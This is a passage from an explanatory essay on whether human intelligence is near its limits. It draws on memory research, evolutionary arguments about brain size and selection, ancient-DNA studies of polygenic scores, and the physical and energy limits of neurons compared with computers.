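The most famous example of the drawbacks of a powerful memory is Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian newspaper reporter whom the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied for about thirty years from the 1920s. Shereshevskii could repeat long tables of numbers and lists of words, sometimes many years after hearing them once, and Luria found no clear limit to what he could remember. But Shereshevskii complained that he could not recognise faces, because each change of expression made them look different. He also had trouble with poetry and abstract ideas, and he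 once worked hard to memorise a table of numbers without noticing that its rows followed a simple pattern.

Luria's account of Shereshevskii suggests that a mind has to lose details to see what experiences have in common, but with one man and no comparison group, we can't separate the effects of his memory from those of his imagery. Shereshevskii had strong synaesthesia, so sounds and words gave him vivid colours, textures and tastes, and he memorised lists by imagining the items along a familiar street. Someone for whom every word calls up a picture may struggle with poetry regardless of how much they remember.

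Later researchers have studied people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can say what they did on most days of their adult lives. The neurobiologist James McGaugh and his colleagues described the first, Jill Price, in 2006. She found her constant memories exhausting. In 2012 Aurora LePort, McGaugh and others compared eleven such people with a control group. The eleven were far better at recalling dated events from their own lives but performed much like the control group on most standard memory tests. They also had more obsessive habits, which may help produce their unusual memory if they keep going over their past.

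Their memories are also imperfect. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues reported in 2013 that twenty people with this ability were as likely as a control group to remember words that had not been on a list and to accept false details about events in photographs. Like other people, they evidently reconstruct the past from pieces.

These studies are evidence against the idea that remembering much more must damage thought, since people with extraordinary memories of their own lives otherwise think much as others do. The studies do not test what would happen to someone who remembered everything in equal detail, because nobody has found such a person. Price's experience suggests that the main problem may be a lack of control over recall, because involuntary memories distract from the task at hand. Remembering more might do no harm if the memories came to mind only when needed.

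In a more direct experiment in 1999, Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor, which helps strengthen connections between neurons. The change made the receptors of adult mice more like those of young ones. The altered mice still recognised an object three days after seeing it, when ordinary mice had largely forgotten it, and they learned a water maze faster. They were also quicker to learn that a place or sound no longer meant an electric shock, though they should have been slower if better memory had made them rigid.

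In 2001 Min Zhuo and colleagues reported a possible drawback. Mice with the same change responded more strongly to lasting pain from an inflammation, though not to brief pain. They may have felt more pain, or they may have remembered the injury better. Either way, the drawback appeared outside learning. Wild mice might have other disadvantages that laboratory mice, with plenty of food and no predators, do not. Such drawbacks could explain why natural selection has not made the change. The pain result is weak evidence that memory competes with reasoning, and a designer who could strengthen memory without affecting pain would avoid this drawback.

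### Looking instead of remembering

People can also look at information again when they need it instead of memorising it. In 1995 Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz asked people to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks by moving matching blocks to a separate area. According to Luo and Franchak (2022), participants picked up one block at a time and looked at the pattern before placing it. They often looked once for the colour and again for the position, although they could easily have remembered several blocks at once.

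In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz then moved the model further away, so that people had to turn their heads and bodies to see it. Each look took about 0.4 seconds longer. Nine people reduced their looks from an average of 1.43 per block to 1.17, which means they remembered a little more. When the blocks were all the same colour, leaving only positions to copy, four people went from 1.6 looks per block to 1.0. People also looked more often when they had to do another mental task at the same time.

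Ballard and his colleagues concluded that people avoid using working memory, even when looking takes longer. They had estimated that a block took 3 seconds with two looks and 1.5 seconds with one. But Gray, Sims and colleagues point out in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006) that people used the faster method only near the end of a pattern, when they had already seen it many times. They had done some of the memorising earlier, so the comparison understated the effort of using memory.

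Gray and colleagues proposed instead that people choose whichever mixture of looking and remembering takes the least time. In their version of the task, grey panels covered the pattern, and each of six groups waited a different length of time before it appeared. The table gives results for four of the groups.

| Delay before seeing the pattern | Looks per pattern | Length of first look | Blocks correctly placed after first look |
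|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.6 s | 2.0 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 1.7 s | 2.4 |
| 0.8 s | 3.7 | 2.4 s | 2.9 |
| 3.2 s | 2.9 | 4.6 s | 3.6 |

A simple calculation shows why the best number to remember depends on the delay. Suppose each look takes L seconds to obtain and memorising k blocks takes another 0.2k² seconds, because later blocks need more rehearsal. The time per block is then

L/k + 0.2k

which is lowest when k = √(L/0.2). If L is 0.8 seconds, the best plan is to memorise two blocks at a time, and each takes 0.8 seconds. If L is 3.2 seconds, it is better to memorise four at a time, which takes 1.6 seconds per block, than to carry on with two, which takes 2.0.

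Gray and colleagues built a much more detailed computer model that included the time people need for eye movements, mouse movements and memorising, and the chance that they will forget. The model learned by trial and error to finish as quickly as possible, and its choices closely matched those of the participants. This is strong evidence that people balance looking and remembering sensibly within their limits, but it does not show that the limits are the best possible. In the simple calculation, a person who could memorise blocks in a quarter of the time would take four at a time even when L is 0.8, and need only 0.4 seconds per block.

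People can also save time in the short run and lose it overall. In an earlier experiment by Gray and Wai-Tat Fu, participants programmed a simulated video recorder. One group had to memorise the details of each show first, while the others could look them up at any time. The other groups often relied on half-learned details because recalling them was slightly quicker than looking them up. They made more mistakes and needed more attempts than the group that had memorised the details.

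Making information harder to see can also help. In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011), people planned more before acting when they had to move a mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see the goal. *Exploiting the soft constraints hypothesis to mitigate interruption effects* (Patrick, Morgan and Smy) describes a copying experiment in which people forgot less after an interruption when the pattern was harder to reach, although the whole task took longer. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people who looked more and memorised less did better on the immediate task but remembered less afterwards.

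People can also compensate for a weak memory by looking more. Böing, Ten Brink and colleagues (2023), in *Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage*, studied 24 people with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by a lack of vitamin B1. In a copying task, the patients relied more on looking than healthy people did. A strong memory is therefore less of an advantage when the information stays in view.

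### From 7 digits to 80

Long-term memory can also partly substitute for a larger working memory. William Chase and Anders Ericsson studied a student, Steve Faloon, who could at first repeat about seven digits, like most people. He practised for about an hour several times a week. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, they reported that he had reached 70 digits after 18 months and showed no sign of levelling off. After about 250 hours of practice, he could repeat about 80.

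Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger ones so that he could retrieve them in a fixed order. But his span for letters did not change, and he could repeat only about six consonants. He had learned to put digits into long-term memory quickly and bring them back in order, without enlarging his working memory.

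Faloon did not need a special gift to do this. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme in which two people with average digit spans trained on strings of 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates, concrete nouns and imagined places. Delaney (2018) explains that such experts succeed because they can recreate the same cues when recalling the digits. Reliable cues can make long-term memory, which is otherwise slow and uncertain, serve almost as an extension of working memory. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch called this long-term working memory.

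Similar skills appear outside the laboratory. Expert telegraphers could fall 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message and still write it down correctly. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat ordinary reading as a similar expert skill. Experiments that interrupt readers support this view. Murray Glanzer and colleagues found that inserting an unrelated sentence after every sentence of a familiar kind of text added only about 0.4 seconds to the time readers took on each sentence of the text. If readers had kept the whole story in working memory, the interruptions should have erased it.

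The two kinds of memory may still compete for some resources. Popov and Reder (2018), in *Frequency effects on memory*, propose that storing something in long-term memory uses up part of working memory, and that familiar things use less. On their theory, Faloon's knowledge of running helped because a familiar time took less working memory to store than four unrelated digits. This would also explain why his skill did not transfer to letters, for which he had no similar stock of meanings.

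A small working memory therefore limits people less than it seems to, because they can work around it in subjects they know well. The main drawback is that each subject takes hundreds of hours of practice. People have limited time to practise, so developing one skill leaves less time for others, even when the memories themselves don't interfere with each other. A mind that learned faster could build the same kind of memory in many more subjects.

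## Whether natural selection has reached an optimum

Many of the limits described so far would be less severe if people had more brain tissue or more energy to run it. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 200,000 generations ago, which seems long enough for natural selection to have produced more of either if it was worth having. Anyone who thinks human intelligence would be easy to improve has to explain why selection has not already improved it.

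### The evolutionary optimality challenge

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) turns this demand into a test for drugs, genetic changes and other proposed enhancements. If there is no good answer, we should suspect a hidden drawback. The paper defines an enhancement as something that improves a part of the body or mind beyond its normal healthy range, or adds a new ability.

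They describe three kinds of good answer. The first is altered trade-offs: a change that was harmful on the African savannah may be useful now because food is plentiful or people do different work. The second is evolutionary incapacity, meaning selection could not have produced the change or has not had time to. The third is value discordance. People want things other than as many descendants as possible, so a change can be good for them but bad for their reproduction.

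A good answer removes only one reason for doubt, since a particular drug may still fail or do harm. The test also does not require selection to have produced perfect designs. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who overrate selection will be too suspicious of enhancements, so a proposal that satisfies even them is more promising.

A cruder argument is that evolution must already have optimised cognitive performance because higher performance is better. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, replies that iodine supplements and coffee both seem to improve it. Neither is a strong counterexample, because iodine restores normal development in people whose diet lacks it, and coffee mainly makes people more alert for a few hours. The three answers are more persuasive when applied to intelligence itself.

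### The price of a brain

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If someone uses 2,000 kilocalories a day, their brain accounts for 400. A brain 10 per cent larger, built in the same way, would need another 40, which is less than half a banana. That is easy to get when food is plentiful, but in a hungry season our ancestors would have had to find it every day or take it from something else, such as growth or fighting infection.

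The gain in intelligence from the extra tissue is less certain. Bostrom and Sandberg gave a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and Bostrom and colleagues later gave about 0.4. In 2015, however, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled many more studies and estimated 0.24. Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent among adults of the same sex, so a correlation of 0.24 implies that people with brains 10 per cent larger score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Even that may overstate the effect of size, because good health in childhood could both enlarge the brain and raise scores in other ways.

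The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. In newborns it accounts for about 60 per cent of total metabolism, and the mother has to supply most of the energy. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that the brain's use of glucose peaks at around age five, when it equals about two-thirds of the energy the body uses at rest. They also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most glucose, which suggests that the brain and bodily growth compete for energy.

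Birth may set another limit. The traditional account, which Bostrom and colleagues follow but other researchers now dispute, is that walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, which limits the size of a newborn's head. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can provide, and in 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that wider hips do not make walking or running less efficient. Others defend a revised account in which a wider pelvis has a different drawback, such as weaker support for the organs above it. Whoever is right, the birth canal limits head size only at birth. The brain more than triples in size afterward, so selection could have produced larger adult brains by prolonging their growth, though a longer childhood would have been riskier.

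These drawbacks are now smaller. Food is plentiful in rich countries, surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, and few children there die before adulthood. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, could pass their test. They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody understands its other functions well enough to know what people would lose by sleeping less.

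People also use their minds differently now. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so selection has had little opportunity to adapt the brain to reading or algebra. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, but an accountant who does the same risks little. Bostrom and colleagues accept that abilities compete, but suggest that a different compromise might be worthwhile, with a greater capacity for abstract symbols even if that left less of the cortex for smell or navigation.

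### What selection could not produce

Some improvements were never available to selection. It could not have added silicon chips to the brain, for example, because no organism can grow them. Others would have required early steps that did harm. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which may do more harm than good in a world without surgery. A smaller appendix seems more likely to become inflamed, so selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually, even if people would be better off without one.

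Selection is also slow. If each copy of a genetic variant raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, the time it takes to spread from a frequency of p₀ to p is about

generations = (1/s) × ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))]

A gene variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them. At 29 years per generation, that is 267,000 years, or most of the time our species has existed. Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure for a recessive variant, which helps only people who inherit two copies, but such a variant would take about ten million generations because almost nobody has two copies at first. Climates, diseases and diets change much faster than this, so our ancestors were probably never perfectly adapted even to life on the savannah.

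Value discordance is another answer. Someone who spends twenty years on a mathematical proof may have no children, in which case selection will not favour the traits that made the work possible. The mice with altered NMDA receptors may be another example, since a person with access to painkillers might accept greater sensitivity to pain in exchange for a better memory.

### Fit, clever and cleverest possible

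People who say that evolution has optimised human intelligence may mean any of three things:

- Humans are at a peak of reproductive fitness, so that any small change would leave them with fewer descendants.
- Humans are at a local optimum of intelligence, so that any small change would make them less intelligent.
- Humans are close to the best possible intelligence, so that no design would be much better.

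Most evidence that selection produces good designs concerns reproductive fitness. But a population can be at a peak of fitness without being at any kind of peak in intelligence. Suppose that ability is the square root of the energy x spent on the brain, that each point of ability adds 10 to reproductive success, and that each unit of energy subtracts c. Then

fitness = 10√x − cx

which is highest when ability, √x, equals 5/c.

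| Ability | Energy used | Fitness when c = 0.5 | Fitness when c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 11 | 121 | 49.5 | 79.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

If each unit of energy lowers fitness by 0.5, selection will hold the population at an ability of 10. Individuals with an ability of 11 are more intelligent but leave slightly fewer descendants. If each unit instead lowers fitness by 0.25, the fittest ability doubles to 20, even though extra energy improves the brain just as much as before.

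Chickens illustrate the difference. In an experiment that raised several strains on the same diet, meat chickens of a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, while those of a 2005 strain weighed 4.2. The 1957 strain evidently grew far more slowly than a chicken can. But modern meat chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, so slower growth was probably better for the birds, and the fast-growing ones would not survive long without farmers to look after them.

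A local optimum of intelligence could be far below the best possible design. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. In the octopus eye, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Small changes to a human eye cannot turn it into an octopus eye, even if that would be useful. If the human brain has similar flaws, selection could have perfected every detail around them without removing them.

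### Many variants of small effect

Genetic studies suggest that humans are not at a local optimum of intelligence. Researchers have compared the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people and found hundreds of places in the genome where one common variant is associated with slightly higher scores than the alternative. Everyone carries a mixture of higher-scoring and lower-scoring variants.

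Suppose that 1,000 such places matter equally, that both variants are equally common at each, and that their effects add up. People inherit two copies of each place, or 2,000 in all, so the average person has 1,000 of the higher-scoring variants. The standard deviation of that number is √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above average.

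That figure should not be taken literally, because researchers measure the effect of each variant in people whose other variants are mixed, and effects that add up in ordinary people might cancel out or do harm in extreme combinations. But a person needs only 22 more of the higher-scoring variants than average to move up by one standard deviation, and many people already have that many. An average human genome is therefore very unlikely to be at a local optimum for intelligence.

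However, some of the associations are misleading. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains that such studies can mistake differences in ancestry or environment for the effects of genes, especially for traits related to education and social status. Comparisons within families remove much of this error, and the estimated effects on years of schooling then shrink considerably but do not vanish.

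### Harmful mutations

Some of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations. Each child is born with dozens of new mutations, a few of which may be harmful, and selection removes those only gradually. Suppose one child in ten has a new mutation that slightly impairs the brain. If each such mutation reduces a carrier's surviving offspring by 1 per cent, it lasts about 100 generations on average. The average number of these mutations per person then settles at 0.1 × 100 = 10.

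Suppose people inherit an average of 10 mutations that each lower IQ by 2 points. The number would vary by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so these mutations alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.3 IQ points. The average person would score 20 points below someone with none of them, and only about one person in 22,000 would have none.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses the balance between mutation and selection to argue that the most intelligent people may just be better copies of the same design as the least intelligent. If so, the fact that their brains are almost identical does not show that a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. In Grace's analogy, an afternoon of repairs might make a rocket car with a broken fuel tank very fast, but someone whose first home-made car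 has just reached two miles per hour could be centuries away from building a rocket car, even if the broken one is no faster.

In the example of harmful mutations, the spread of IQ scores depends on how often mutations arise, how much they lower IQ and how quickly selection removes them. The spread would be the same whether improving the mutation-free design was easy or impossible, so the existence of geniuses is weak evidence that better minds are easy to design. Grace claims only that the mutation explanation is likely enough to weaken the inference, not that mutations cause most of the variation.

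Harmful mutations are also a problem for the idea that people are already as good as they can be. Even if the human design were perfect, nearly everyone would have a flawed copy, and repairing the flaws would make most people more intelligent. Repair alone could not take anyone beyond that design, but a new combination of useful variants might.

### Recent selection in ancient DNA

If human intelligence had settled at a fixed peak of fitness, the genetic variants associated with it should have changed little in frequency in recent millennia. Akbari, Perry and colleagues looked for such changes across many traits in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026). They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. For each variant, they tested whether when people lived helped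 to predict its frequency, after allowing for their ancestry. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome.

They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the variants associated with a trait today and give more weight to those with larger effects. The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a margin of error of 0.12. The rise came mostly more than 2,000 years ago and involved hundreds of variants, most too weak to stand out individually. Brain volume showed no such trend.

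This does not mean that IQ rose by 11 points, because the score is an imperfect predictor of IQ. If the correlation between them is 0.3, for example, someone whose score is 0.74 standard deviations above today's average would be expected to have an IQ only about 3 points above average. The total genetic change could be larger, since unidentified variants may also have changed, but the scores alone cannot show whether it was.

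*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The two studies probably share many of the same remains, so their results are not fully independent. A separate score, based on parts of the genome linked to the evolution of language, stayed stable. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* likewise found no overall selection on variants associated with dyslexia over the past 15,000 years. If the scores are reliable, selection changed some mental traits and left others largely unchanged.

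The main difficulty is knowing what selection favoured, since there are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age. Many of the variants associated with higher scores are also associated with a lower risk of traits related to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the intelligence score as a side effect. The direction of selection can also reverse. Akbari and colleagues note that variants associated with more schooling became less common in Iceland during the last century.

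Polygenic scores are also unreliable for people unlike those in the original study. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* warns that two groups can have different average scores without a matching difference in the genes that affect the trait. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that socioeconomic measures explained differences in accuracy about as well as genetic distance did. People who lived 8,000 years ago differ from modern volunteers both genetically and socioeconomically.

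Migration can look like selection too. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to different amounts of steppe ancestry, not to selection. When Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, an apparent trend in height disappeared, but the trend in the intelligence score remained. They also found selection on variants associated with schooling when they used effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry could not have produced the same error. Studies within families gave weaker support.

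The anthropologist Hawks adds in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that the method assumes a constant strength of selection and will miss many changes in its strength or direction. Evidence from other regions is much thinner. Hawks reports that the same team found 40 selected variants in 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found 31 clear signals of selection among 7,244 people from five regions of the world.

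With these cautions, the results are moderate evidence that human beings were not at a fixed optimum when farming began. Hawks attributes the recent burst of selection to new ways of life and to larger populations, in which more useful mutations arise. On this account, the optimum moved and selection followed it. If the intelligence score reflects real ability, small genetic changes also made people more intelligent within the past ten thousand years, which could not have happened if they had already been at a local maximum of intelligence.

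### More capacity, many abilities

Comparison with other primates also suggests that selection can improve many abilities together. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that humans have greater general capacity than other primates, meaning the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. Many other theories of human uniqueness propose a single special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to understand other minds.

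They point out that other primates have some success at nearly every skill once thought to be uniquely human. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-step and two-step solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three to four learned the three-step solution. Humans also do better at basic tasks, such as remembering objects and learning simple associations, and a special adaptation for language would not explain this advantage.

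Cantlon and Piantadosi think selection probably acted on the number of neurons in the cortex. An embryo's supply of neurons depends on how many cells can produce them and how long those cells keep dividing, so fairly simple genetic changes could increase it. Crows may be a parallel case, since they match primates on many tasks and their neurons are packed about as densely.

If this theory is right, human evolution mainly enlarged the capacity that mental abilities share, so they could improve together even if they competed for it. The theory does not specify how far this could continue, and Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about why one person is more intelligent than another. But the theory gives no reason to think that humans' current capacity is a natural stopping point.

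In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation than to the most intelligent species possible. Genetic evolution is slow, while culture can change within a lifetime. Once a species is just intelligent enough to accumulate technology, it can build a civilisation before selection has made it much more intelligent. Humans went from the first farms to the first computers in only about 400 generations.

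Humans could be the most intelligent species on Earth whether the highest possible intelligence was slightly above their level or far beyond it, so their rank is no evidence that they are near a ceiling. The claim that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilisation is less secure. People had brains about as large as ours roughly 300,000 years ago but did not farm until about 12,000 years ago. They may have lacked a stable climate or a large enough population rather than intelligence. In that case, our ancestors could have spent some 10,000 generations at about the same level of intelligence, which is long enough for selection to bring them close to a peak of fitness.

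### The best case for near-optimality

The long pause in brain growth is good evidence for a balance between the benefits and drawbacks of larger brains. Brain size had roughly tripled over about three million years, so selection was clearly able to increase it. The simplest explanation for why it stopped is that more dangerous births, slower childhoods and a greater need for food would have outweighed the benefits of further growth. Brains could still have improved in ways that cannot be seen in skulls.

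Animal experiments show that greater ability can reduce fitness. In a 2013 study, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the two groups. Large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. In a 2003 study by Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, fruit flies bred to learn better had larvae that competed less well when food was scarce.

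The evolutionary optimality challenge predicts drawbacks like these. But the experiments also count against a local optimum of intelligence, since a few generations of breeding made the guppies better at learning. The fish and flies lost reproductive success or the ability to compete for food, but as far as these results show, they did not become worse at any other kind of thinking.

Evidence of similar drawbacks in people is mixed. Common variants associated with autism tend to go with slightly higher intelligence scores, which may mean that some variants improve thinking while raising the risk of autism. Variants associated with schizophrenia tend to go with lower scores. In Akbari and colleagues' data, the polygenic scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell over the same ten thousand years in which the score for intelligence tests rose, the opposite of what we would expect if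 higher intelligence came at the expense of mental health. The recent trend in Iceland is a real reproductive disadvantage, but it probably has more to do with educated people starting families later than with any flaw in their brains.

A defender of the trade-off argument can reasonably say that selection has had time to spread most of the available improvements that had few drawbacks, and that the remaining ones would have made life harder for a hunter-gatherer. This is a good reason to be wary of a pill that promises a better memory with no side effects, but a much weaker reason to expect a limit on intelligence itself, because the best-supported drawbacks are hunger, difficult births, slow growth and fewer offspring. If someone could supply the energy and avoid the other drawbacks, intelligence would reach a limit only if making brains larger or more active stopped improving thinking.

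## Physical limits of the brain

Even with unlimited food, a brain would have to send its signals through living cells, which are slow, noisy and bulky compared with computer components. A machine may be able to avoid these limits if they come from the materials of a body, but not if they come from physics, which applies to every thinker.

### Fast axons are thick

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses along fibres called axons. Channels in the axon's membrane open and let in charged atoms, which raises the voltage in the next stretch of membrane and opens the channels there. Many axons have a fatty insulation called myelin, which lets the pulse jump between gaps in the insulation. In an insulated axon, the pulse's speed in metres per second is roughly six times the axon's width in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but the space the axon takes up grows with the square of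 its width.

| Width | Speed | Time to travel 10 cm | Relative space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | 6 m/s | 17 ms | 1 |
| 5 µm | 30 m/s | 3.3 ms | 25 |
| 17 µm | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 289 |

In an axon without insulation, signal speed grows only with the square root of width, so doubling the speed takes sixteen times the space. A brain with only fast axons would have room for far fewer of them, or would have to be so large that signals had much further to travel. In 2002 Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues calculated that delays within the brain's grey matter are shortest when wiring fills about three-fifths of it. The actual proportion is close to this, so selection seems to have balanced the trade-off well.

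The trade-off comes from the brain being made of living tissue. Signals in a metal wire travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster than in the fastest axon.

### Why neurons are mostly silent

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, because its ion channels need around a millisecond to recover after each spike. The average rate is far lower. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

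Energy is the main limit on how often neurons fire. After every spike, the cell has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated that the brain has enough energy for fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in its cortex to be highly active at once. If spikes account for half of the brain's 20 watts, firing ten times as often would raise the total to 110 watts. The whole body of someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses only 97 watts.

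People cannot greatly increase their brain's power use to solve a difficult problem. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks use only 5 per cent more energy than rest, or about one extra watt.

The maximum firing rate of neurons is a limit of living tissue, since transistors can switch a billion times a second. The average firing rate is low because the brain's energy supply is limited. Machines have limited energy too, but their supply can be much larger.

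### Noise in thin axons

Thinner axons would save space, but they would also produce false signals. Each ion channel is a single molecule that heat can open or close at random. In a wide axon, these random changes mostly average out. A thin axon has fewer channels, and each one has a larger effect on the voltage. By the standard equations for current in a cable, the effect of one open channel is proportional to the axon's width to the power −3/2, so it is about 32 times as large in an axon a tenth as wide.

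In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated false spikes in axons from rats and squid. The journal summary *Axon size matters* reports that these spikes become exponentially more frequent as axons get thinner. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) reports that they disrupt communication in axons narrower than about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, which is about the width of the thinnest known axons.

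Axons somewhat wider than the limit still lose information. Faisal and Laughlin simulated an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for a common type in the cerebellum. It produced about one false spike per second. The timing of real spikes varied by 0.38 milliseconds at the start of the axon and by 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres, by which point each spike carried 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable, but an axon of that width takes up six times as much space as one 0.2 micrometres wide. Researchers can rarely record from such thin axons, so the evidence comes mainly from models. But the same kinds of error appeared in both the squid and rodent models, and persisted when Faisal and Laughlin changed many of the channels' properties by half.

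Noise is a physical limit because heat disturbs small devices of every kind. The minimum axon width of 0.1 micrometres is a biological limit, because it depends on how much current one ion channel lets through. The narrowest metal wires in current chips are less than a fifth as wide. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that very small neurons also lack room for the mitochondria needed to power their spikes, which is an entirely biological problem.

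### Larger brains need more wiring

If a brain doubled in volume and each neuron kept the same number of connections, the length of the axons would grow with the cube root of the volume, so the wiring would take up 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, times as much space. Real brains come close to this. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammals and found that the volume of white matter, the long-distance wiring, grows as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23.

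If the human cortex followed that pattern, doubling its grey matter would multiply its white matter by 2.35 and raise the white matter's share of the total from 44 to 48 per cent. Signals would travel 29 per cent further. To keep the delays the same, insulated axons would have to be 29 per cent wider, so they would take up 67 per cent more space for the same length and push everything further apart again. The brain could save space by having fewer long connections, but then its regions would share less information.

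This limit comes from geometry, so it also applies to machines, but they can grow much larger before delays become a problem. Light in a glass fibre crosses a building 100 metres wide in half a microsecond. The fastest axons take 2,000 times as long to carry a signal 10 centimetres.

### Erasures and operations

Physics also sets a minimum for the energy that some steps in a computation release as heat, whatever the computer is made of. Resetting a bit to 0, so that nobody can tell whether it used to be 0 or 1, releases at least

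E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match the brain. His main method starts with the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. There are 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21.

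The figure of 7 × 10^21 is for erased bits and 10^15 is for arithmetic operations, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the brain uses seven million times more energy than necessary. An operation on an ordinary chip can erase thousands of bits, while a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its calculations backwards, could in principle erase almost none. The table gives the brain's apparent energy use as a multiple of the minimum under different assumptions.

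| Operations per second | If each erases 1 bit | If each erases 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 700 million | 700,000 |
| 10^15 | 7 million | 7,000 |
| 10^17 | 70,000 | 70 |

Carlsmith was also estimating how much computation a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, which may be very different from how much the brain does. He gives the example of a graphics chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors that can switch 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per switch gives 2 × 10^19 operations a second, but the chip performs only about 10^14. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful computation in the same way, or understate it if synapses do more than the simple models assume. Some of the brain's 20 watts also goes to keeping its cells alive.

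### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, makes the missing assumptions and concludes that the brain uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy for a computer of its size. His first step concerns reliability. Heat can flip a bit by accident, and in a simple model the chance of this is

error = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's limit the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. Reducing it to one in 10^15 takes 50 times as much energy.

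In his second step, Cannell treats a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which uses this energy to pass a bit to the next. He estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring carrying 10 bits a second, which would need about 1 watt to signal reliably. He adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, which he thinks multiply signals with a precision of up to 8 bits, using about 100,000 charged particles each time. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

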